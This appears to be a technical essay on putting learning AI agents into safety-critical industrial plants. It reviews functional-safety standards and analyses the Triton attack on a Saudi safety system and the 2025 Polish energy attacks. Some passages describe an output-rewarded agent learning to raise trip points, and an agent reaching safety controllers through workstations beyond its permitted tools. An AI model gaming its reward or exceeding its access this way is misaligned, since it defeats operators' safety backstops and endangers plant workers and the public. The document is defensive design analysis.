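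*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, interprets IEC 61508 as not recommending AI above SIL 1 and taking no position at SIL 1. On this reading, the standard does not rule AI out, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. The post gives complexity as one of the main objections to using AI.

This reading rests on a narrower entry in the 2010 edition's table of software design techniques, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which concerns using AI to deal with faults in a system. The entry was written long before anyone proposed using a deep network as a pressure controller. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, since a company may still use the technique if it explains why and the safety assessor agrees.

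Another entry in the same table probably matters more for agents that keep learning. Above SIL 1, the standard advises against dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself during operation. TR 5469 counts a robot's continual adjustment of its own network weights as dynamic reconfiguration, but leaves regular updates to managed procedures. On that reading, the advice applies to learning during use, not to a frozen network.

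The standards committees are slowly reviewing both entries. In May 2026, Belliardi, secretary of the IEC committee for industrial measurement and control, reported that every part of the third edition of IEC 61508 was still in progress, as were all three parts of ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469 (*Extract from Standards Landscape, Ongoing Activities & Strategy*, 2026).

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it only provides information, whereas part 1 of TS 22440 will contain requirements. The German standards body DIN's page for that part, *Artificial intelligence*, describes it as a document for use with existing functional-safety standards, so it won't replace IEC 61508. Part 3 will give worked examples. The comment period on a committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

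Such projects often run late. Egawa and Mariani expected TR 5469 in the summer of 2023, but it came out in 2024. Even if the new documents appear soon, hardly anyone will have applied them by the end of 2026. For now, a company that wants to put a learning agent in a plant has to work mainly with a 2010 standard and an informative report, while EU law is adding further duties.

### Why retraining is a problem

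Change control works well for conventional software because engineers can usually tell which modules a change affects. But training a neural network on new data can change thousands of its parameters, and every output may depend on them. TR 5469 points out that data added to reduce one risk can weaken what the network had learned about another. Verifying "every affected module" then means repeating all the tests.

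BCOOLER went through about 45 versions in three months. If full validation took one week per version, validating them all would have taken about 45 weeks. Belliardi describes the same problem with repairs, since engineers can patch a faulty component in ordinary software but may have to retrain an entire learned model.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, argues that approving a system that keeps learning in use would require showing that every change it could make to its own behaviour is safe. The study considers this infeasible in most cases and deals mainly with models that developers train once, before use.

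A frozen model can still become unsafe through drift, which TR 5469 divides into two kinds. In data drift, the inputs come to differ from the training data. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the correct output changes, for example when a machine starts running faster and needs a larger safety distance.

A reasonable compromise is to retrain the model away from the plant and install new versions only occasionally. TR 5469 suggests that engineers plan for foreseeable changes from the start by writing down what will trigger an update and which checks must follow. Myklebust and colleagues propose a separate updating component that retrains the model offline under human control and releases it only after verification. They also add steps to the IEC 61511 life cycle for preparing data, training, watching for drift and deciding when to retrain. Existing functional-safety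 standards cover none of these steps. The Chinese server-room system, which can retrain every few months, would fit this process much better than the hotel agent, which trains every night.

The hotel agent's developers use an automatic evaluator to check each candidate, but this would count as verification only if they had good evidence that the evaluator catches dangerous models. TR 5469 calls for such evidence about simulation tools before anyone relies on them. Also, if engineers keep adjusting a model until it passes the same tests, passing gradually becomes weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

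### Should learned components be inside safety functions?

Adelard's study gives the strongest argument for keeping learned components out of safety systems. In British nuclear practice, the case for a computer-based safety system rests on the developer showing excellent work at every stage of production and independent assessors then examining the result. A learned model weakens both parts. Its training data takes the place of a complete specification, so reviewers can't trace a requirement to the piece of software that fulfils it. Its output can also change abruptly between two similar inputs, so independent testers who get good results on both can't conclude that it behaves well on the inputs in between.

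Hazard analysis is also harder, because it depends on knowing how each component can fail, and with a learned controller it may be unclear what counts as a failure. Adelard notes that the first steps of a good but unconventional plan can look just like a fault, a problem familiar to the operators at Yokkaichi.

According to the study, an AI component currently can't match the reliability of conventional software except in the simplest applications, and if people could define the right response to every input, they could probably write an ordinary program instead. They can define it for the fuel tank, where "Close the inlet valve at 19.92 metres" is a complete rule. A neural network could do the same job, but it would be harder to check.

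The argument is weaker where nobody can write the rule. TR 5469 gives the example of a warehouse robot that has to stop before it hits something. A neural network estimates distances from the robot's camera images, and those estimates determine whether it stops. The learned software therefore makes decisions inside a safety function, at level A1. A company could insist on conventional sensors, but they may miss hazards that a camera would reveal. Such cases are probably far less common in process plants, because most trips there depend on a level, a pressure or a temperature.

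Supporters of admitting such components can also cite statistical evidence. TR 5469 describes testing a model on many cases and calculating an upper limit on its error rate. If a function passes n independent tests without a failure, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that a function reaches at least SIL 1 takes about 30 failure-free tests, SIL 2 about 300 and SIL 3 about 3,000.

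Real demands are too rare to supply this many tests. At 0.1 demands a year, 300 would take 3,000 years. Nearly all the tests would have to use simulations or recorded events, and they count only if they resemble the demands the plant will face. The hotel agent's first simulator learned to associate open valves with hot rooms, so thousands of successful tests on it would have proved little. Three hundred variations on one stuck gauge also wouldn't count as 300 independent tests. Each retrained version is a new function, so its count starts again from zero.

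Statistical evidence seems most useful for a frozen model that has a narrow task, such as recognising a person in a camera image, and plenty of real examples. It is much less convincing for rare upsets in a chemical plant, which safety functions exist to stop.

Adelard doesn't recommend banning AI, because British nuclear operators have to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and AI might remove more risk than it adds, for instance if a robot cleans up a contaminated area so that people don't have to enter it. The operator would have to justify the whole system, including the people and conventional protections around the AI, because it can't establish enough confidence in the AI component alone. The study recommends developing ways to assure systems that inform, advise or exercise limited control before attempting full autonomy. The Yokkaichi agent, which moves two valves within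 fixed limits and which operators can switch off, roughly fits "limited control".

A more modest use of a learned component is in diagnostics. Suppose a learned monitor finds 60 per cent of hidden valve failures soon after they happen. The rate of failures that stay hidden drops from 0.01 to 0.004 a year, and with annual tests the probability of failure on demand (PFD) improves from 0.005 to 0.002. If the monitor stops working, the PFD returns to 0.005. False alarms would take up some maintenance time, but the shut-off function would still be entirely conventional.

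This holds only while the plant keeps testing as before. Because the monitor finds most failures, a manager might reasonably question the need for annual tests. If the plant tested every two and a half years instead, the PFD would be 0.004 × 2.5 ÷ 2 = 0.005, the same as before the monitor was installed. But if the monitor then failed, the PFD would rise to 0.0125, and the function would drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1. A change to the maintenance schedule can therefore make an extra precaution essential, even if nobody alters the monitor's software. TR 5469 says that the assessment of a diagnostic can change depending on whether safety relies on it.

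## The 2017 attack on a Saudi plant's safety system

Risk calculations assume that the safety instrumented system (SIS) remains separate from the rest of the plant, but proof tests, which show whether a shut-off valve still closes, don't check this. In 2017, intruders moved through the networks of a Saudi refinery and petrochemical complex and installed malware on its safety controllers. The malware, which researchers call Triton or Trisis, was the first known to target an SIS. The safety system shut the plant down twice, and neither event led to a disaster.

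### Two shutdowns, two months apart

E&E News identified the site in 2019 as Petro Rabigh, a joint venture of Saudi Aramco and Sumitomo Chemical that covers about 12 square kilometres on the Red Sea coast. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) also names Petro Rabigh. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that no company had identified itself as the victim by October 2022.

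The intruders had access to the company's office network by May 2017. On 2 June, one safety controller tripped and halted the refinery. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after seven days. At 19:43 on 4 August, six controllers forced another shutdown. E&E News reports that engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or out in the plant.

This time the company called in security specialists, who found the malware. The August outage lasted ten days. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which seems low for a company with annual sales of more than $9 billion, or roughly $25 million a day.

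In March 2022, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute linked to Russia's defence ministry. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, he is charged with conspiring to damage an energy facility, attempting to damage one, and conspiring to commit computer fraud. Prosecutors allege that Gladkikh and others designed the malware to stop the safety systems from working while everything appeared normal. Instead, it caused a fault that set off the two shutdowns. The indictment is an allegation, but the US government has also publicly attributed the malware to the institute.

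### Why the plant stopped instead of exploding

The safety controllers were Triconex units from the French company Schneider Electric. Each has three processors that run the same logic and vote on every output. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, explains that if one processor disagrees with the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service. This design handles random hardware faults well. In August, a check that compared the application code on the processors failed, and the controllers went to their safe state.

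Andy Kling of Schneider Electric told Automation World that the system had "responded appropriately" (*Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, 2017). That is fair, because the controllers found a mismatch and stopped the process without waiting for anyone's approval.

But the intruders caused the mismatch by mistake. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes it to bugs in the malware. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the attack, said the company "got lucky", according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). Kling accepted that without the shutdown, the malware could have stayed on the system for years.

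Fail-safe design works only for faults that the equipment can detect. If an engineer enters the tank's trip level as 20.92 metres instead of 19.92, all three processors use the same wrong number, and the controller runs normally with a trip point almost a metre above the top of the tank.

The plant was also lucky that nothing else went seriously wrong in the meantime. A disabled safety system causes no harm until it is needed. If the tank needs its trip once every ten years on average, the chance of needing it during a two-month fault is about 1.7 per cent, rising to 39 per cent if the fault lasts five years. Relief valves and other physical protection might still have limited the damage at the Saudi plant, but Gutmanis said the worst case included a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

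### The warning in June

Trouble with the safety system in June had already given the company a chance to find the intruders. Accounts differ on why it missed that chance. Gutmanis said Schneider Electric helped with the troubleshooting, collected logs, studied them in its laboratory and diagnosed a mechanical problem. Schneider Electric said it was not on site and that the company itself removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Disconnecting the power had cleared the processors' memory, so the laboratory could test only whether they still performed their safety function. They did, and Schneider Electric returned them.

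On either account, nobody recognised the attack, and the intruders stayed in the network for two more months. The laboratory test correctly showed only that the hardware worked. That meant something else had tripped the plant, and the company restarted it without knowing what.

It would have been worth copying the controller's memory before cutting its power, though this is easy to say in hindsight. Equipment can trip for ordinary reasons, and a refinery loses money every day it stands idle. Jeffries and colleagues recommend training operators to consider a cyberattack when they deal with system faults, and planning in advance whom to call.

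After an unexplained trip at a plant with a learning agent, investigators also have to consider the agent as a possible cause. The specialists who inspect the safety controller may know little about the agent, so the company should save the agent's inputs, outputs and model version along with the controller's memory.

### How the separation wore away

The two conditions at the plant that mattered most were the SIS's connection to the operations network and a physical key left in the position that permits reprogramming the affected controllers. Dragos' *TRISIS* describes the connection as contrary to best practice. The attack would have been considerably harder with the key in the "run" position, which blocks program changes.

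Schneider Electric's list of the conditions the malware needed, in Automation World's *Triton Gone Wild*, also includes a specific older controller model. All the conditions had to hold at once, so removing any one would have stopped this malware. The plant could have removed two of them without buying a new controller.

Gutmanis said the plant had a secure architecture on paper. In practice, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, the barrier between the office and plant networks was poorly configured, and a distributed control system (DCS) workstation was also connected to the safety controllers. Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* adds that staff had left the controller cabinets unlocked. It quotes consultant Eric Cosman, who called leaving the key in the program position inexcusable.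 People sometimes do this when they expect to make another change the next day and the cabinet is far away.

A safety controller can lose its separation from the wider plant network without anyone deciding to give it up. Dragos describes how a company might connect the two to collect data for managers and process engineers. Each connection has a sensible purpose, but operators may not know about all of them. It can also be unclear which department is responsible for security. Phil Neray of the security firm CyberX told Dark Reading that the plant had not clearly defined which team had to make sure that the security controls worked.

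The affected controller model came on the market in 2001, and the plant installed it in 2007. If there was a 5 per cent chance each year that someone would add a lasting connection or leave the key in the wrong position, the chance of at least one such lapse over the ten years to the attack would be about 40 per cent. If the company checked every year and fixed any lapses, the separation would be missing only about 2.5 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a stuck valve, which is a good reason to test the separation as regularly as the valve.

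Real rates may well be higher. Tofino Security's *#1 ICS and SCADA Security Myth* quotes an American homeland-security official who said that hundreds of assessments had never found an operations network fully separate from the office network, and that the average was 11 direct connections. This is an old statement and doesn't concern safety systems specifically. A more directly relevant 2020 study by LOGIIC, an oil and gas security consortium, examined safety instruments and found a "pervasive industry-wide security problem", according to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Building a Resilient World*.

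The FBI recommends procedures for changing the key position, regular audits of the keys, and an alarm on operator screens whenever a controller is in program mode. Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* warns that some weaknesses remain even with the key in the run position, so the network still has to be separate. Schneider Electric released a corrected controller in June 2018, but the FBI warned almost four years later that older versions were still in use.

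### The case for joining control and safety

Many companies deliberately connect the two systems, for decent reasons. Operators can follow the state of the SIS on their normal screens. The systems can share wiring, support staff and sensor data, which saves money. A disagreement between a control sensor and a safety sensor can also reveal a fault in either. Engineers who use one set of tools for both systems have less to learn and fewer settings to copy by hand, so they should make fewer mistakes.

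Curtis, in *Open to cyber attack*, adds that people who believe their safety system is isolated may let their guard down and do things that break the isolation. Curtis works for Siemens, which sells automation equipment, but the Saudi plant fits this description quite well. Its drawings showed the safety system as separate, and people seem to have relied on that.

Dragos replies that in a tightly connected design, anyone who gets into the control network may be able to attack the SIS directly. A stricter design puts the safety controllers and their engineering workstation behind a barrier that lets other systems read data but not send commands. Engineers then have to go to that workstation to change the safety logic, but this is a minor inconvenience because safety logic should change much less often than ordinary control settings.

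The reply is convincing for plants with serious hazards, because most of the benefits depend on data leaving the SIS, while most of the danger comes from commands entering it. A one-way link can put safety readings on the operators' screens and let engineers compare sensors. The company still loses the savings from shared hardware and tools, and if it separates the networks completely, it also loses the use of safety-sensor data in ordinary control.

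Curtis's warning about complacency is a reason to keep checking that the two systems are separate. A company that neglects the barrier between them may not take better care of a single system that does both jobs, so the warning is only weak support for combining them.

Learning agents will probably add to the pressure to integrate safety systems with other plant systems. An agent can often make better predictions with more sensors, and a safety system's readings are attractive because engineers maintain and test its sensors carefully. A project team could easily ask only to read this data and end up with a connection that also carries traffic into the safety system.

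### What to deny an agent

For the SIS to remain a backstop against an agent's mistakes, the agent has to do without some access that would be convenient:

| What to deny | What could go wrong | What the agent can have instead |
|---|---|---|
| Write access to the SIS | A bad command changes a trip point or switches off a safety function | A one-way copy of the safety system's data |
| Shared sensors | One false reading affects both the agent's action and the trip | Separate control sensors, with safety readings only for comparison |
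| Shared engineering stations | Control software can reach the safety logic | A station with no connection to the safety network |
| Shared credentials | An account for routine control work also permits safety changes | An account limited to listed control functions |

The FBI's general recommendations for safety systems cover much of this. They include isolated safety networks, one-way gateways and engineering workstations that never connect to any other network. False readings played no reported part in setting off the Saudi shutdowns, so the shared-sensor entry is based instead on accidents like Buncefield and on calculations about shared faults.

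The restrictions also have to cover the software around the agent. A language-model agent might have no safety controller on its list of tools but be able to run programs on a workstation that has access to one. A list of the agent's permitted actions would then understate what it could change. Engineers need to check which machines and accounts the agent can reach, and check again after each maintenance shutdown or software update.

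An agent could also affect the safety system through people. If an agent in advisory mode wrongly concludes that a trip is spurious and recommends bypassing it, an engineer who trusts the agent can turn the key and make the change. Network barriers don't prevent this, so before anyone changes the safety system, someone should check the reason for the change without relying on the agent.

### An agent is not an intruder

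The people who installed Triton apparently wanted to stay hidden. According to the FBI, they came back after the August shutdown to find out how the company had responded. An agent that simply makes mistakes has no reason to conceal them or to return after engineers remove it. Its logs should therefore be good evidence after an accident, provided they are complete and the agent cannot alter them.

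An intruder can also deliberately combine failures that would rarely coincide by chance. The intruders at the Saudi plant had breached the DCS too, so they might have been able to create the emergency that the disabled safety system was supposed to handle. The 1.7 per cent calculated for the tank assumes that demands come at random, so it is of little use for estimating the risk from an attacker who could choose when to cause one.

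A well-meaning agent with access to both systems could still cause both failures through one error. If it wrongly decided that the tank's level gauges were reading too high, it might keep filling the tank and raise the trip point to prevent what it expected to be a false alarm. With access only to the inlet valve, the agent would still keep filling the tank, but the trip would stop the flow.

Optimisation can do similar damage even when the agent has no mistaken belief. Trips interrupt production, and real emergencies are rare. An agent that is rewarded for output and can move the trip point would therefore score better by raising it in nearly all of its training. Its errors would be systematic, so rules designed for random equipment faults are too weak for it.

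Dragos judged that physically damaging a plant would take detailed knowledge of the process, which an outsider would struggle to get from the network alone. That difficulty protects a plant less against a learning agent, which may already know a great deal about the process from years of plant data.

A plant therefore still needs separation, regular checks and a proper explanation of every trip when its agent errs without intent. It also needs defences against stolen credentials and hidden access, because an intruder who takes over the agent gains whatever access it has. These defences would also matter if the agent itself tried to get around its restrictions. An intruder cannot reach the SIS through the agent if the agent has no route to it.

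## The 2025 attacks on Polish energy sites and the limits of old equipment

Eight years after the attack on the Saudi plant's safety controllers, intruders in Poland attacked more ordinary equipment. On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, they damaged devices at more than 30 wind and solar farms, tried to erase computers at a combined heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers, and attacked a manufacturing company. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, reported these details a month later in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). In August 2026 the team disclosed another attack from the same morning, on a smaller heat and power plant.

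Britain and the EU attributed the attack on the grid to Russia's security service, the FSB, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026). In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), Lee, who heads Dragos, blames a single group for this attack and the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid. Learning agents played no reported part in the Polish attacks, but Lee says some companies are exploring AI agents for wind, solar and battery farms.

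### Farms that kept generating

A wind farm sends its electricity through a substation, where a transformer raises the voltage to 110 kilovolts for the distribution grid. The substation is normally unstaffed and also contains the remote terminal unit (RTU) that links the farm to the regional grid operator.

The electricity doesn't pass through the RTU, and a turbine's own controller can keep the turbine running without new instructions from the grid operator. The farms therefore kept generating power when the intruders disabled the RTUs, but the grid operators could no longer monitor or control them as intended, according to an alert from the American agency CISA quoted by CyberScoop.

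This is a fairly good way for a system to fail, as long as the last settings stay suitable. A farm that nobody can control will keep producing even if the grid has too much power, which could contribute to a grid collapse in worse conditions. Poland's transmission operator saw no effect on stability, and CERT Polska cites analyses that found the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped producing. But CERT Polska also warns that the intruders had enough access to risk interrupting generation, so the farms' design only partly explains why they kept producing.

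Steady output was also poor evidence that the sites were working properly. In two cases the intruders disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate the damaged section. A site can generate normally without a working relay until a fault occurs. An agent or a person judging the farms by their output might therefore have found nothing wrong.

Repairs were harder than usual because engineers normally maintain these substations remotely, and the remote connection had failed. The intruders had also made communication devices at the sites unreachable, apparently to slow the repairs. SecurityWeek reports that some of the control devices were permanently damaged. If a crew needs four hours per site, including the drive, one crew would need 120 hours for 30 sites, or fifteen eight-hour shifts. A company that plans its crews and spare parts for one failed remote terminal unit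 (RTU) at a time will have far too few of both when similar devices fail together.

An agent that ran all 30 farms from a central office would have lost control of them all at once, so its fallback would have had to be in place at each site beforehand.

### Two heat plants

At the larger heat and power plant, the intruders tried to run malware that destroys data. Protective software on the plant's computers blocked it, and the heat stayed on. The intrusion had begun much earlier, and the plant's records include suspicious activity from March 2025.

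Software like this can run on servers and office computers, but usually not on a programmable logic controller (PLC). The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, reached its PLCs. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the PLCs stopped at around 7:00, shutting down a steam turbine and the system that treats water for the process. The plant could no longer generate heat and electricity together. Its operators responded quickly, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

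The company assumed that contractors doing maintenance at the time had made a mistake, so it reported the event only for information. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks that day and investigated anyway. Engineers at the Saudi plant had likewise found an ordinary explanation for their first shutdown.

The operators began restoring the controllers at about 7:30, but the intruders stayed in the network until about 10:10 and might have been able to stop the controllers again before then.

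To get the plant running, the operators reset the PLCs to their factory settings and reloaded backups of the control logic. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs, which the manufacturer confirmed were unrecoverable. The investigation took more than three months and relied partly on records from outside the plant. One damaged device elsewhere still had a useful event record, only because its older software happened to keep the record through a reset.

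The operators had good reasons to restore the plant quickly in December, but they would have needed a copy of the logs stored elsewhere to restore heat quickly and still preserve the evidence. Poland's transmission operator is now due to set up and run an incident response team for the energy sector, according to netTG.pl's *Polska energetyka wzmacnia ochronę przed cyberzagrożeniami*. The team may help companies connect one unexplained failure with another.

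### What old equipment keeps an overseer from doing

Industrial equipment is often much older than the software that a company wants to connect to it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* estimates that a plant depends on one vendor's firmware for 15 to 30 years, longer than the 10 to 15 years that NIST estimates for equipment life. Operators can't inspect the source code or install security software on the PLCs, and the vendor may have stopped supporting them. A controller from 2006 could therefore receive commands from a newly trained model. If the model tends to choose a bad combination of two permitted valve positions, the overseer may be unable to add a check to the controller itself. The check would then have to run on another machine, and the controller would still accept commands that bypass it.

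Many older industrial protocols also lack authentication, so a command carries no proof of who sent it. Suppose a valve receives an instruction to open to 80 per cent, but the agent's log contains a command for 60. The overseer can't tell from the message whether the agent's software garbled the command, an operator overrode it or an intruder replaced it. A separate recorder close to the valve would show the mismatch but might not identify the sender.

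However, older connections can have advantages. Polish grid operators typically require communication with the farms to pass through simple serial links. CERT Polska notes that this makes it less likely that someone who controls a substation can attack the grid operator's network. A modern connection could give an agent much more data, but the operator would have to replace that protection.

Rare maintenance windows make it harder to roll back a model. Engineers can replace the Yokkaichi agent without touching the controllers, but a change that also requires new logic in a PLC may have to wait for the next planned shutdown. With one shutdown a year, engineers who discover a fault at a random time wait six months on average to fix it. Until then, they can only keep running the faulty setup or switch the agent off.

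Rolling back the model alone can create a new fault. For example, engineers might change a fuel tank's level signal from metres to per cent, retrain the agent to match, and later restore the old model. When the tank is at its target of 15 metres, the gauge reports 75 per cent. The old model interprets this as 75 metres and shuts the inlet. The smaller heat plant recovered quickly in large part because it had usable backups of its control logic. A plant with an agent also needs to save the model that belongs with each version of that logic.

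PLCs also have little computing power. A PLC can easily compare a command with a fixed maximum or restrict how fast a valve moves, but it usually can't run ten neural networks or simulate a distillation column 30 minutes ahead. The overseer has to run those checks elsewhere, so they depend on the network. If the connection fails, the PLC may lose contact with both the agent and its monitor. It therefore needs a simple rule of its own, such as returning the tank's level to 15 metres if no valid setpoint arrives for ten minutes.

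Without logs, people can't reconstruct a decision, and old devices may keep only a short record or lose it in a reset. The amount of data is rarely the problem. An agent like BCOOLER, with 50 readings and 12 settings every five minutes, handles 17,856 numbers a day, or about 52 megabytes a year at eight bytes each. Engineers can save the agent's inputs, outputs and model versions on another machine, but they also need a record from the equipment to find out what happened next.

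Even complete records can mislead if they are inconsistent. Suppose an agent sends a command at 10:00 and the valve moves a minute later, but the valve's clock is seven minutes slow. Its log would record the movement at 9:54, before the command that caused it, and an investigator could reasonably conclude that an operator or a fault had moved the valve. Differences in units, sensor names and measurement intervals across 30 farms would also make it hard to compare the agent's behavior between sites, and the agent would be learning from the same inconsistent data.

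Lee argues that too many companies already can't work out the cause of an industrial incident, and that autonomous decisions will make this worse. Lee's company sells monitoring and so stands to gain from this argument, but the smaller heat plant is a good example of the problem. An agent could help in one way, because software can record every action it takes, while an operator who adjusts a valve by hand may not record why.

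### What "return to manual" is worth

Ten years before the Polish attacks, workers in Ukraine restored a grid by hand. On 23 December 2015, attackers struck three regional power companies there within 30 minutes and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies needed staff at the substations to restore it, and switched the control centre from automatic to manual mode, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*. Power returned within hours. But the companies were still working under constraints more than two months later, according to NDTV's *US Sophisticated Attackers Hacked Ukrainian Electric Grid*.

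This worked partly because a circuit breaker stays closed once someone has closed it, but many industrial processes need constant attention. On the Yokkaichi column, 48 hours of manual control would take 192 rounds of valve adjustments. Where an agent had been making adjustments more often than people can, operators taking over would have to run the plant less efficiently, with wider safety margins.

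Few industrial companies are confident that they could work by hand for long. The SANS Institute, a security training company, surveyed 696 practitioners in 2026 and asked if their critical processes could run safely for more than 48 hours without central control. Only 15 per cent said they were fully capable, as Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*. Another 34 per cent said they were partially capable, and 40 per cent did not know. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report by the OT Cyber Coalition, cites the survey and calls for making resilience a central aim of American AI security policy.

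The 15 per cent is a self-estimate, so it could be too high or too low. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, points out that the survey had seven vendor sponsors, several of which sell industrial monitoring tools. I find the 40 per cent more worrying, because a company that doesn't know can't sensibly count manual operation as a fallback. SANS also asked senior security executives what would happen if an attack fully compromised their office systems. All who answered expected production to continue, and 62 per cent expected to rely on manual controls for a time. The executives were a smaller sample and answered a different question, but their optimism is hard to reconcile with the practitioners' answers.

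The survey figure doesn't directly measure how well plants could manage without a learning agent. "Return to manual" can mean quite different things:

| What the plant loses | What still works | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that chooses setpoints | Conventional control loops and operator screens | Choose the setpoints, or leave them fixed |
| An agent that drives valves, as at Yokkaichi | Operator screens and the other control loops | Adjust those valves from the control room |
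| The central control system | Local controllers and hand-operated equipment | Go to the equipment, read local gauges and operate it there |

SANS asked about the situation in the bottom row. Switching off a misbehaving agent normally leaves a plant in one of the other two situations, which are much easier to handle. But an attack or a network failure can remove the agent and the central control system at the same time, so a company that has practised only the easier situations may not be ready to lose both.

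A plant can also lose the ability to run by hand without anyone noticing, for example when an experienced operator retires or someone removes a local gauge. In the SANS survey, 68 per cent of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. As with a stuck shut-off valve, only regular tests will reveal the problem. If a plant loses this ability once every five years on average, and each test leads to a quick repair, annual tests would leave it unable to run by hand about 9 per cent of the time. With a test every five years, this rises to 37 per cent.

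Twenty-nine per cent of respondents test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16 per cent have never formally tested them. The executives reported that 58 per cent of programmes require plant managers and frontline operators to take part in drills, compared with 83 per cent for office IT security. SANS recommends testing at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*).

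A plant that uses an agent could have its staff practise manual control for one eight-hour shift a month and lose only about 1 per cent of the agent's savings. Staff would need to run the plant by hand during that shift, because BCOOLER's daily alternation with a conventional controller gave people no practice in moving valves.

Some failures last much longer than 48 hours. Lee asks what would happen if an AI vendor failed and its product became unavailable overnight. SANS asked a similar question about each company's main automation vendor, and 58 per cent of respondents said they would have to stop operating within a year. Few plants could staff continuous manual control for that long, so a conventional controller that can run the process indefinitely is a much better fallback for an agent than manual control. Manual operation is most useful in the first hours, when operators need to steady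 the process or shut it down safely. Shutting down is often the better choice in a chemical plant, but stopping a heat plant for long in a Polish winter is itself harmful.

### Replacing equipment or building around it

New controllers can remove several of these limits by authenticating commands, keeping longer logs and rejecting altered firmware. But the Polish sites suggest that buying new equipment is not enough. Some of the damaged RTUs could already check whether new firmware was genuine, but nobody had switched the check on, and it had a flaw that the manufacturer fixed in a later version. Many devices still had their default passwords. Using the existing protections would have been cheaper than replacing the equipment, and a company that neglects these settings may well neglect them on new devices too.

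Replacement is also slow. Hinton reports that when SANS asked how long it would take to move to another automation vendor, 42 per cent of respondents said one to three years, 28 per cent said three to five, and 6 per cent said they would have to rebuild the facility. Replacing a single controller is easier than changing vendors, but it still requires an outage and new testing.

A company that keeps its old equipment can restrict what reaches it. A one-way link that carries data out of the plant suits an agent that only predicts or advises. It doesn't suit an agent outside the plant that has to send setpoints in, or a grid operator that needs to command a wind farm. The company can put the agent on the plant's side of the link and use the link only to copy the agent's records out. Otherwise, it needs a command channel with fixed logic that accepts only listed setpoints within set ranges. That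 logic should run on a separate device that the agent can't change.

Operators also need a plan for closing a barrier completely. British and partner agencies included an isolation plan in their January 2026 principles for connecting operational technology, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. If an agent depends on the connection, the plan has to specify which controller takes over when someone cuts it. After the attack on the smaller heat plant, CERT Polska advised companies to treat any network they don't control as they would the internet, even if it is private.

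Monitoring around old equipment can compare commands with the agent's log and with the physical response. How much this helps depends on the time available. Respondents to the SANS survey detected 41 per cent of their incidents within 24 hours, but the intruders at the smaller heat plant began at about 5:30 on the day of the attack and had stopped the turbine by about 7:00. Detection the next day would have been too late to prevent the outage. However, the intruders had first entered that network on or soon after 18 December, which left more than a week to detect them before they did any damage. Similarly, monitoring can catch an agent's policy that drifts slowly towards a limit, but stopping a single harmful command requires a fixed check in the command's path.

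The time to make these changes may be getting shorter. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in laboratory tests in 2026, AI models were increasingly able to plan operations on unfamiliar industrial systems.

For most existing plants, adding protections around the old equipment seems the better first step, because a company can do much of it without waiting for a long shutdown. During planned outages, it should then replace the devices where a wrong command could do serious harm and no other fixed limit would prevent it. Until the company replaces such a device, the agent can stay in advisory mode, receiving readings over a one-way link while an operator enters the settings by hand. This takes operators' time, as Google found with its first AI cooling system, and probably loses some of the savings, but it also gives operators regular practice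 running the plant themselves.

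## The 2025 Iberian blackout and how failures cascade

Poland's grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 of the attacked wind and solar farms had stopped at once. Spain's grid was less robust on 28 April 2025, when it collapsed in under 90 seconds and took Portugal's down with it, leaving about 55 million people without electricity. Learning agents had no reported part in this. Much of the equipment involved followed its settings, and the blackout came largely from how those settings interacted.

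### Frequency, voltage and reactive power

The current in a European grid completes 50 cycles a second. The generators in conventional power stations spin in step with this frequency and with one another. If people use more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If they use less, it rises.

Frequency is normally almost the same across a connected grid, but voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, varies from place to place. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains for non-engineers. Coils and capacitors store energy and return it twice in every cycle, so some energy flows back and forth without doing useful work. Reactive power measures this flow. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. Reactive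 power can't travel far without causing large voltage differences, so operators have to control voltage with equipment near the problem.

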